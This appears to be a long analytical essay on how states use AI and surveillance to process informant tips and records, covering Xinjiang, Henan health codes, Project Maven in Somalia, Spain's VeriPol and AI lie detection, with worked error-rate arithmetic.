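The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and let their superiors monitor them. Such a score can work somewhat like a quota, because it rewards officials for filling in the forms whether or not the answers are true. One official said that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. A tired official might choose the first plausible reason on the menu.

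Officials also had reason to fear being too lenient, because the government's security campaign detained officials whom it considered disloyal. Let p be the chance that superiors would later judge a person dangerous, L what an official would lose by having cleared that person, and c what the official would lose by reporting somebody harmless. Reporting the person is then the safer choice if:

p > c / (L + c)

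If the two mistakes are equally bad for the official, he reports people who are more likely than not to be judged dangerous. If missing someone who would be judged dangerous is 100 times as bad for him as reporting someone who wouldn't be, he reports anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being judged dangerous. The second case is probably closer to Xinjiang, where detainees had no right to a lawyer and no effective way to challenge an official's judgement.

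The rules about relationships multiplied the effect of each entry. For example, the platform flagged people related to somebody who had left the country or started using a new phone number. Suppose it flags 10,000 people in a city of a million, and each has ten relatives or contacts who are neither flagged already nor linked to anyone else who is. Flagging them too brings the total to 110,000, or 11% of the city, and one false entry can put ten more people under investigation.

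People who tried to correct a discrepancy could make things worse. A student living abroad, whom Human Rights Watch called Aylin, said an official had phoned her mother and asked how long she had used her phone number. Her mother said 11 years, but the police insisted it was seven. Frightened, her mother accidentally hung up, then used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later, the authorities detained them both for buying the SIM card and using it to call Aylin.

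### What the Aksu list shows

Human Rights Watch (2020) later obtained a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The platform had apparently flagged them before officials evaluated them and sent them to "political education" camps. Reasons for suspicion included wearing a veil, studying the Quran and making a pilgrimage to Mecca, according to The New Arab's *China using facial recognition, big data to track and detain Uighur Muslims*. One woman came under suspicion because of phone calls from abroad, which turned out to be from her sister.

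A list of detainees can't show how many people the platform flagged but officials left alone. The reasons may also be incomplete, because an official could have decided to detain someone and then found a reason in the records. But the list does show that correct inputs could be enough to send someone to a camp. The woman had received the calls, so corroboration would only have confirmed them. The injustice lay in treating a call from a relative as a sign of danger.

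Human Rights Watch concluded that catching people involved in real terrorism did not seem to be a central aim of the platform. This makes the platform's error rate hard to define. A person detained for studying the Quran is a false positive if the platform is meant to find terrorists, but not if it is meant to find anyone who practises religion without permission.

### Red health codes in Henan

In Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, officials deliberately falsified a system's records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, apps in China gave people a coloured code. Green let them into public places, while red meant they might be infected and had to quarantine. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan shut their online services, and customers could not withdraw their savings. In June, many customers who had travelled to Zhengzhou to get their money or protest, or were planning to, found that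 their codes had turned red.

Local staff reportedly blamed the red codes on database errors, according to Global Times. An official investigation found that two senior local officials had ordered them. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the two had three others carry out the order, including a deputy manager of the city's big-data company. In total, 1,317 depositors received red codes, 871 of them while outside the province.

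The officials had identified the right people and changed their records, so better identification of the public would not have prevented this. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the investigators did not explain how the officials had obtained the depositors' details. One depositor said that the codes of four relatives in her registered household had also turned red.

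The depositors exposed the abuse partly because each could see their code on a phone. By comparing codes, they could show that the people affected had no link to an outbreak but were all depositors. Someone on Lavender's list gets no warning. A former detainee told Human Rights Watch that he learned of his restrictions in Xinjiang when an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall.

The authorities dismissed one of the two senior officials, demoted the other and gave the remaining three officials lighter penalties. Three weeks later, more depositors reported red codes, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Many said their codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline, which suggests that public health was not the reason for the red codes.

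### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software used in the 2026 war on Iran, began with computer vision, which recognises objects in images and video. Its developers first trained the system on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, reports that the system arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces.

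The investigation compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. The table uses its figures as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with the deaths per strike calculated from them:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
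| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

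The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reports that this removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Strikes were already increasing before Maven reached Somalia in the last weeks of Trump's first year in office. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archived article, counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia that year, more than triple the number in the year before.

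The figures therefore can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. They also provide no evidence that it made strikes safer, although the toll might have been higher without it. A fairer test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, told the investigators that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

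### Disputed counts of the dead

Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths. The minimum figures in the Maven comparison add up to 104, above the estimate's low end of 91. The estimate includes only better-supported reports, so the comparison probably includes some weaker ones. Local witnesses can be mistaken, and al-Shabaab benefits from reports of civilian deaths.

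The official count can also be wrong. Experts told The Intercept that looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. The Intercept (2019) also questioned how the military had decided that the people killed in some strikes were fighters. If an army records a dead farmer as a militant, its data will show a successful strike, and anyone who uses those data to judge or train targeting software will repeat the mistake.

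A Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that the military had followed its standard procedures, according to The Intercept (2023). The rules therefore allowed the strike on the information available, so it is hard to blame the sensors alone.

### Computer vision and local tips

A correct detection can also contribute to a wrongful attack. Shabibi reports that during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from an olive press, lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who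 was in it.

The same limit applies when a strike starts with a tip from a local partner, who may be the only source on which group the men in a truck belong to. Suppose a partner sends 100 tips about militants' trucks. Fifty are true, 25 describe a real truck that belongs to a rival militia, and 25 describe a truck that doesn't exist. The software finds a truck 95% of the time when there is one, and reports one 10% of the time when there isn't.

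It then confirms about 48 of the true tips, 24 of the tips about the rival and two or three of the inventions. The share of true tips rises from 50% to 64%, but the share of tips that would lead to a strike on the rival also rises, from 25% to 32%. At Galkayo in 2016, before Maven reached Somalia, software that recognised armed men would have identified them correctly, and the strike would still have killed local militiamen instead of al-Shabaab fighters.

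Long observation from the air could sometimes expose a false tip, for example if the men kept returning to a government base, but only if someone looked for evidence against the tip. Because the Pentagon discloses so little about its use of AI, outsiders can't tell how often staff in Somalia looked for such evidence, or how often they treated a detection as confirmation.

### What people still supply

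The software took over different kinds of work in each system, and left different people able to distort the result:

| System | Work that software took over | What people still supplied | Who might distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Scoring people from phone and contact data | Training examples, the threshold and the final check | Commanders who want more targets, or militants who pass on their phones |
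| Xinjiang platform | Tracking people and comparing their movements with registers | Forms from home visits and judgements about who is suspicious | Officials who fear looking lenient or want a good score |
| Henan health codes | Showing who could travel or enter a public place | Changes to the records behind the codes | Officials who wanted to stop a protest |
| Maven in Somalia | Searching drone video for vehicles and people | Tips, strike rules and judgements about who the people were | Partner forces with local rivals |

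Lavender went furthest in replacing people who name suspects, since a phone record can put a man on the list without anyone accusing him. Maven replaced some of the analysts who watched video, but not the partner who told them where to look. ICE's tip-sorting model likewise makes reading tips faster, but people still write them.

Replacing the neighbour as an informant also gives more influence to people inside the system. An official who lowers a threshold, ticks "suspicious" or switches a code to red can affect thousands of people at once, without having to persuade anyone the way a villager with a grudge has to persuade an officer.

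## Whether AI can detect manipulated inputs

When a villager with a grudge makes a false accusation, software might detect the lie from the way he tells it or by checking his claims against other records. The first method has performed poorly so far, and the second is more promising but works only for some kinds of claim.

### VeriPol and false robbery reports

In 2018, the Spanish National Police introduced VeriPol, a program that read the text of a robbery report and estimated how likely it was to be false. People sometimes invent robberies, for instance to claim insurance on a mobile phone. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues built VeriPol from 1,122 reports filed in 2015, of which they counted 588 as false and 534 as true (*Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, 2018).

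VeriPol counted words and grammatical features and gave each a weight. "Lawyer" and "insurance" made a report look more likely to be false, and "bus" and "beard" made it look more likely to be true. True reports tended to be longer and to describe the attacker, while false ones focused on the stolen property.

VeriPol's developers tested it by leaving out one report at a time, training it on the rest and having it classify the missing one. It classified 91.5% of the reports correctly, catching 545 of the 588 false ones and flagging 52 of the 534 true ones as false. Two police officers who read 659 of the reports got 76% and 73% right, compared with VeriPol's 93% on the same reports.

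VeriPol's answer counted as right if it matched the label given by one experienced officer, who had spent two years reviewing the reports. He set aside many reports he was unsure about, so the test left out the hardest cases. If he tended to label reports false when people couldn't describe their attacker, VeriPol would have learned to do the same, and both would be wrong about a woman whose attacker came from behind.

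VeriPol also analyzed police officers' paraphrases of what complainants said. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* quotes an officer as saying "we never do a strict transcription." An officer who doubted a story might have written a shorter report, and VeriPol treated short reports as suspicious.

How far police could trust a flag depended on what share of reports were false, which nobody knew. Police had proved about 4% of Spain's robbery reports false in 2015, but more than 80% of robbery cases remained open. The developers roughly estimated the real share at 57%, based on the department that had exposed the most false reports. At VeriPol's test error rates, about 93% of flags would be right if 57% of reports were false, 70% if 20% were false, and 28% if 4% were false.

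### Confessions as proof

In June 2017, the developers tried VeriPol for a week each in Murcia and Málaga. Two officers who specialised in false reports went to each city, and police ran the program on all new robbery reports and all of that year's open cases. They then questioned people whose reports it had flagged, and about 84% confessed to lying. The paper's table lists 80 cases closed as false, although its text gives 64. Even the lower figure was about four times the two cities' usual total for all of June.

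Not all of that increase can be attributed to the program, because police don't normally review months of open cases with specialists beside them. The pilot had no comparison group in which the specialists worked without VeriPol.

The developers treated the 84% confession rate as the minimum share of correct flags, since some liars might not have confessed. But 84% is a guaranteed minimum only if nobody confessed falsely. Suppose police question 100 people whose reports were flagged, of whom 70 lied. All 70 confess, and so do 14 of the 30 honest people, because an officer insists that the computer has caught them. The confession rate is then 84%, although only 70% of the flags are right. The pilot could not measure how often people confessed falsely, because police counted a report as false only after a confession.

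*Applications of Data Science in Policing*, by Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados, reports that all 21 officers who answered a survey after the pilot thought VeriPol could be useful. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) reports that police later used it less, analysing 49,702 complaints with it in 2019 and 3,762 in 2022. Police judged 4.7% of the 2019 group false and 13.6% of the 2022 group, perhaps because by 2022 officers mainly ran the program on complaints they already doubted.

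The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The interior ministry said VeriPol's results were not valid in court proceedings, while a summary by the University of Oxford (2025) links the decision to changes in EU regulation. A month before the police stopped using it, researchers at the University of Valencia had criticised the small sample and the 57% estimate. In the Spanish edition of their report, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), they called VeriPol the least transparent of three police and prison tools and warned that it might disadvantage people who speak Spanish less well. The police released too little data for the researchers to confirm this, or for anyone outside the police to say how well VeriPol worked.

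### The polygraph and the ten spies

Governments had relied on a doubtful lie detector long before VeriPol. A polygraph records physical responses, such as heart rate, while somebody answers questions. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of American scientists imagined using it to screen 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. They assumed that the test was more accurate than the research supported:

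| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but it clears eight of the ten spies. Doctors face a similar problem when they screen for a rare disease, but they can often follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The committee noted that the polygraph had no such follow-up test.

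The committee still thought polygraphs might deter spies or prompt some to confess, because people believe in them. The Spanish police likewise hoped that publicity about VeriPol would discourage false reports. A lie detector can therefore be useful as a bluff, but the committee warned that officials who believe the bluff may relax their other precautions.

### Language models as lie detectors

Newer AI is not much better than older methods at detecting lies from their wording. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 25 years of research. When half the statements were lies, software classified 74.4% correctly on average, slightly better than the roughly 70% that people achieve when they score statements by hand with a structured method. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between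 studies, large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models.

Even 74% may be too high. Only 36 of the 289 research reports used fully verifiable statements, and developers had tested fewer than a quarter of the programs on data from a new source. Programs also performed poorly when lies were much rarer or much more common than truths. If nine in ten statements were of one kind, the average program would classify about 84% correctly, whereas always guessing the more common kind would get 90% right.

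Chatbots that read or watch a statement and give a verdict have done worse. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with a Google model, whose accuracy reached 57.7% at best. Tekip's *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. At that rate, a tip line that relied on such a model would reject about four out of five honest reports.

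In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) then had four language models judge whether 700 statements were true, with and without access to the main writings on each of seven theories of lying. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without them. The choice of theory had a much larger effect on how often they judged statements to be true, which was 32% of the time with one theory and 88% with another.

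These were not the strongest models of 2026, so later ones may do better. But *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that larger models did not do notably better than smaller ones. Markowitz and Levine mention an earlier study in which language models reached nearly 80% on testimony from real trials. But researchers who use trial transcripts often infer who lied from the court's decision, so a model may score well by predicting the verdict.

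Even a better model could not detect some lies, because they leave no trace in the text. An informant can write "I saw him carry a rifle into the house" whether or not it happened. Lie detection would also miss harmful reports from people who aren't lying. A villager who repeats a rumour may believe it, and the woman in Telavaag who reported the British agents out of spite was telling the truth.

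A program that is right three times in four could at least help staff decide what to read first. If a tip line received 100 reports, 15 of them true, the program would put about 33 in the priority pile, including 11 true ones. The share of true reports in that pile would be about a third, up from 15% overall. Staff would still have to read the other pile eventually, since it would contain the remaining four. They might also ignore the program when they most need it. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted such systems less the more certain they were that somebody was lying.

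Wording is also easy to change. VeriPol's developers published its words and weights, and noted that their analysis could show people how to get away with a false report. Someone making a false report could use the paper to choose which details to invent, such as an attacker's beard or a number plate. They could now ask a language model to add convincing details without reading the paper.

### Agents that look for evidence

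Markowitz and Levine point out that, according to one of the seven theories, evidence and confessions are the best ways to detect a lie, and the models in their test had neither. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks using databases and other tools, can look for evidence.

Agencies could begin by having AI agents check the tips that nobody has time to check. If each check cost 50 cents, checking the roughly 515,000 web tips that ICE expects each year would cost about $258,000. An AI agent could also ask the sender follow-up questions straight away. It could discard the most tips where it could test the claim itself, as with the reports to curl.

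Agents could also compare records that no single person can alter. Suppose an army checks every name on its payroll against four databases kept by separate organisations, such as a bank and a phone company. An invented soldier has an 80% chance of failing to match each one. A real soldier has a 5% chance, because of typing errors and delays:

| Mismatches needed to raise a flag | Invented soldiers caught | Real soldiers flagged |
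|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 19% |
| Two | 97% | 1.4% |

Requiring two mismatches reduces the army's detection rate very little and spares most of the honest soldiers. But if clerks filled three of the databases by copying the fourth, a false entry in the fourth would appear in all of them and produce no mismatch. The 5% figure also depends on most people's records being in order, and it could be far higher after a war or a flood.

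Agents could also search court files, land registers and contracts for ties between an accuser and the accused. At Azizabad, the security contractors' own files described the feud between the two strongmen's camps. If officers had seen those files before the raid, they might have asked whether their informants belonged to either side.

A tie between the accuser and the accused is a reason to check a tip more closely, but it doesn't show that the tip is false, because the people who know most about a crime often know the criminal. Suppose 20 of 100 tips are malicious and false. A search finds a recorded dispute behind 16 of these, and also behind 24 of the 80 honest tips. Of the 40 tips with a dispute behind them, 40% are false, compared with 7% of the rest. An officer who threw out all 40 would lose 24 honest ones. Accusers would also learn to send their tips through a relative with no recorded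 disputes.

### Replacing the people in between

AI could replace some of the people a ruler relies on for information, which would make him less dependent on subordinates who tell him what he wants to hear. Interpreters, census takers, district officials and partner forces all have their own interests, and a ruler who doubts them can usually only send other people to check. Software can translate a phone call without an interpreter from a rival clan, and count houses in a satellite image without relying on an official whose budget depends on the count.

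*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, makes part of this case. It argues that systems that process huge amounts of data and act without a human in the loop already amplify authoritarian power. Its main concern is that courts and legislators can't restrain such systems, not whether the systems give rulers an accurate picture. But one of its examples suggests that mistakes can last longer. It says discriminatory features went undetected for years in secret risk-scoring systems, including a Dutch program for finding welfare fraud.

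An official who lies to his superiors may be the only person who would notice that a record is wrong. Replacing him with software removes his lies but also his local knowledge. The ruler still depends on whoever supplies the software and maintains its databases, and a company selling surveillance technology has reasons to exaggerate how well it works.

### The calibration argument

L. Jason Anastasopoulos, who teaches public administration, and the political scientist Jie Lian think AI will leave rulers with much the same problem as before. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, they argue that any system for predicting threats needs a threshold, and that every threshold does harm. A low one brings innocent people under suspicion and creates new grievances, while a high one lets real opponents organise. Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* that "there's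 no perfect setting" for the threshold.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons why better AI won't solve this. The first is that real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people for ten threats. It flags nearly all ten, but also about 10,000 innocent people. The second is that citizens adapt once they know which signals count. The third is that local officials distort the data, hiding incidents when the leadership wants stability and inflating threats when it wants vigilance. They conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

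Anastasopoulos and Lian's main historical example is China's zero-COVID policy. Local officials enforced it rigidly until protests broke out in November 2022, and in December the government suddenly relaxed it. They call this cycle "threshold whiplash". But economic strain also pushed the government to change course, and the health codes were not designed to find dissidents. The episode is good evidence that arbitrary controls cause anger, but weaker evidence about software that predicts who will oppose the government.

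### How far cheap checks weaken it

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is true of a single test with fixed error rates, but two more independent checks would clear nearly all of the innocent people it flags.

Until recently, a thorough second check took too many people. If an officer needs ten hours to investigate each of 10,000 flags, the work takes 100,000 hours, or a year for about 55 people. AI agents could do much of it for a fraction of the cost. This would also ease the choice that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe between letting software act alone, which multiplies mistakes, and having people review its output, which is slow.

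Even when AI makes checks easy to run, they still have to be independent, and more agents reading the same files don't provide independent checks. Suppose 1,000 of the million people are traders and journalists who travel constantly, change phones and meet strangers. In every record the authority holds, they look like organisers of a protest. Agents can't clear them by rechecking those records, so the ten real targets will make up only about 1% of the group. To distinguish the targets from the others, the authority needs a new kind of information, such as a report from somebody who attended the meetings, and that person may have reasons to lie.

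Faster software also helps against some kinds of adaptation. If people invent a new code word every month and censors need a month to learn it, the censors understand the current word half the time, according to the formula for jammers in Iraq. If a language model learns it in a day, they understand it about 97% of the time. Speed doesn't help when people stop writing and meet in a park without their phones.

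The problem of officials' incentives may be the easiest of the three to reduce. A central government could compare a district's report of a quiet month with hospital admissions and phone traffic. A local official can leave an incident out of his own report more easily than he can hide every other record of it. The comparison is less reliable if he also controls the hospital and the phone company.

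The word "perfect" makes the argument easier to defend but less reassuring. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can help authoritarian governments identify known suspects, filter predictable content and sort leads for human review. A ruler doesn't need to find every opponent, only enough to stop the rest from organising. He may also be willing to detain many innocent people for each real opponent, as the authorities in Xinjiang apparently were.

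### What computing power cannot supply

Some of VeriPol's problems would remain even with unlimited computing power. Measuring a program's errors requires knowing the truth in a representative set of cases, and nobody had such a set for Spain's robbery reports. A more powerful program trained on the same labels would copy the labelling officer's judgement more exactly, including his mistakes.

Intent is harder still to detect, because it may not exist yet when the authority looks for it. Someone watching a protest from a window may not have decided whether to join the next one. Software can estimate what people like him usually do, but no second source can confirm a decision he hasn't made. If he has decided but told nobody, an agent can compare all his records and still not find his decision.

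Confessions can then make an inaccurate system look accurate. Suppose software flags 1,010 people, ten of them real opponents, and the police interrogate everyone. The ten confess, and so do 600 innocent people who want the interrogation to stop. In the police files, about 60% of the flags now appear correct, but only about 1% are. If the developers retrain the software on these confessions, more than 98% of its examples of opponents will be innocent people.

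An authority could guard against this by not telling interrogators whom the software flagged and having them also question some people it did not flag. If the unflagged people confessed just as often, the confessions would not be evidence that the software was right. A security service that needs confessions to justify its arrests has little reason to run such a test.

### False evidence made with AI

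People who make false accusations can use AI too. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which the principal of a high school near Baltimore, Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and stopped working at the school during the investigation. In April, police arrested the school's athletic director and said he had used AI to imitate the principal's voice. The principal had been looking into whether the athletic director had misused school money. In 2025, the athletic director accepted a conviction, without admitting guilt, for disrupting the school's activities.

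Specialists found signs of AI in the recording. The police also traced the email account that had sent it, and the dispute over money suggested a motive. The investigation took about three months. Although a school can wait that long before dismissing someone, an army that hears a recording of a man planning an attack for the next day has to decide much sooner whether to act on it.

Easy forgery also makes genuine recordings less convincing. Suppose an officer thinks an accusation has a 10% chance of being true, then receives a recording that supports it. If a true accusation is 50 times as likely as a false one to come with such a recording, the chance rises to 85%. If forgery becomes so easy that it is only twice as likely, the chance rises to just 18%. An honest witness with a real recording will then struggle to persuade the officer, and a guilty man can say that the recording is fake.

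AI can also make a false story consistent. A fabricator could use an AI agent to check his story against published maps and satellite images before he sells it, to avoid a mistake like Curveball's wall. He could also have it write five witness statements that agree on the main events but differ in small details, as honest ones do, so an analyst looking for shared mistakes would find none.

A forger can invent the evidence he supplies, but he can't easily change what a phone company recorded or what a satellite photographed last year. If he claims that a man attended a meeting in a certain village on a certain night, the man's phone records may contradict the claim. A careful forger will therefore leave out the date and place, so an officer should press for details that other records could disprove.

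### Which inputs favour whom

AI helps the watcher most where a false claim conflicts with records that its maker doesn't control. It helps the people being watched, or those who accuse them, where no such records exist:

| Input | Whom AI favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll or register entry | The watcher | Agents can compare it with other organisations' records |
| Report of a tank or a building | The watcher | A drone or satellite can look, though a good decoy may fool both |
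| Identity of a known suspect | The watcher | Software has a face or fingerprint to compare |
| Flood of tips | Neither side clearly | AI makes tips cheaper both to write and to check |
| Accusation about loyalty or a private conversation | The accuser | AI can fabricate support for it, and often no other record exists |
| Public praise for the government | The watched | People can write what is safe, whatever they believe |
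| Plan that somebody has told nobody about | The watched | It leaves nothing to compare |

These advantages depend on who controls the other records. An official who can edit both the payroll and the databases used to check it can make them match, no matter how many agents the army uses to compare them.

Accusations that nobody can check also harm some of the people under surveillance. A man who keeps his opinions to himself is harder to find, but his silence doesn't protect him from a neighbour who invents an opinion for him. If the neighbour produces a fake recording of a conversation on a particular evening, the accused may need his phone's location history to prove that he was somewhere else. He won't have that evidence if he left the phone at home to avoid surveillance.
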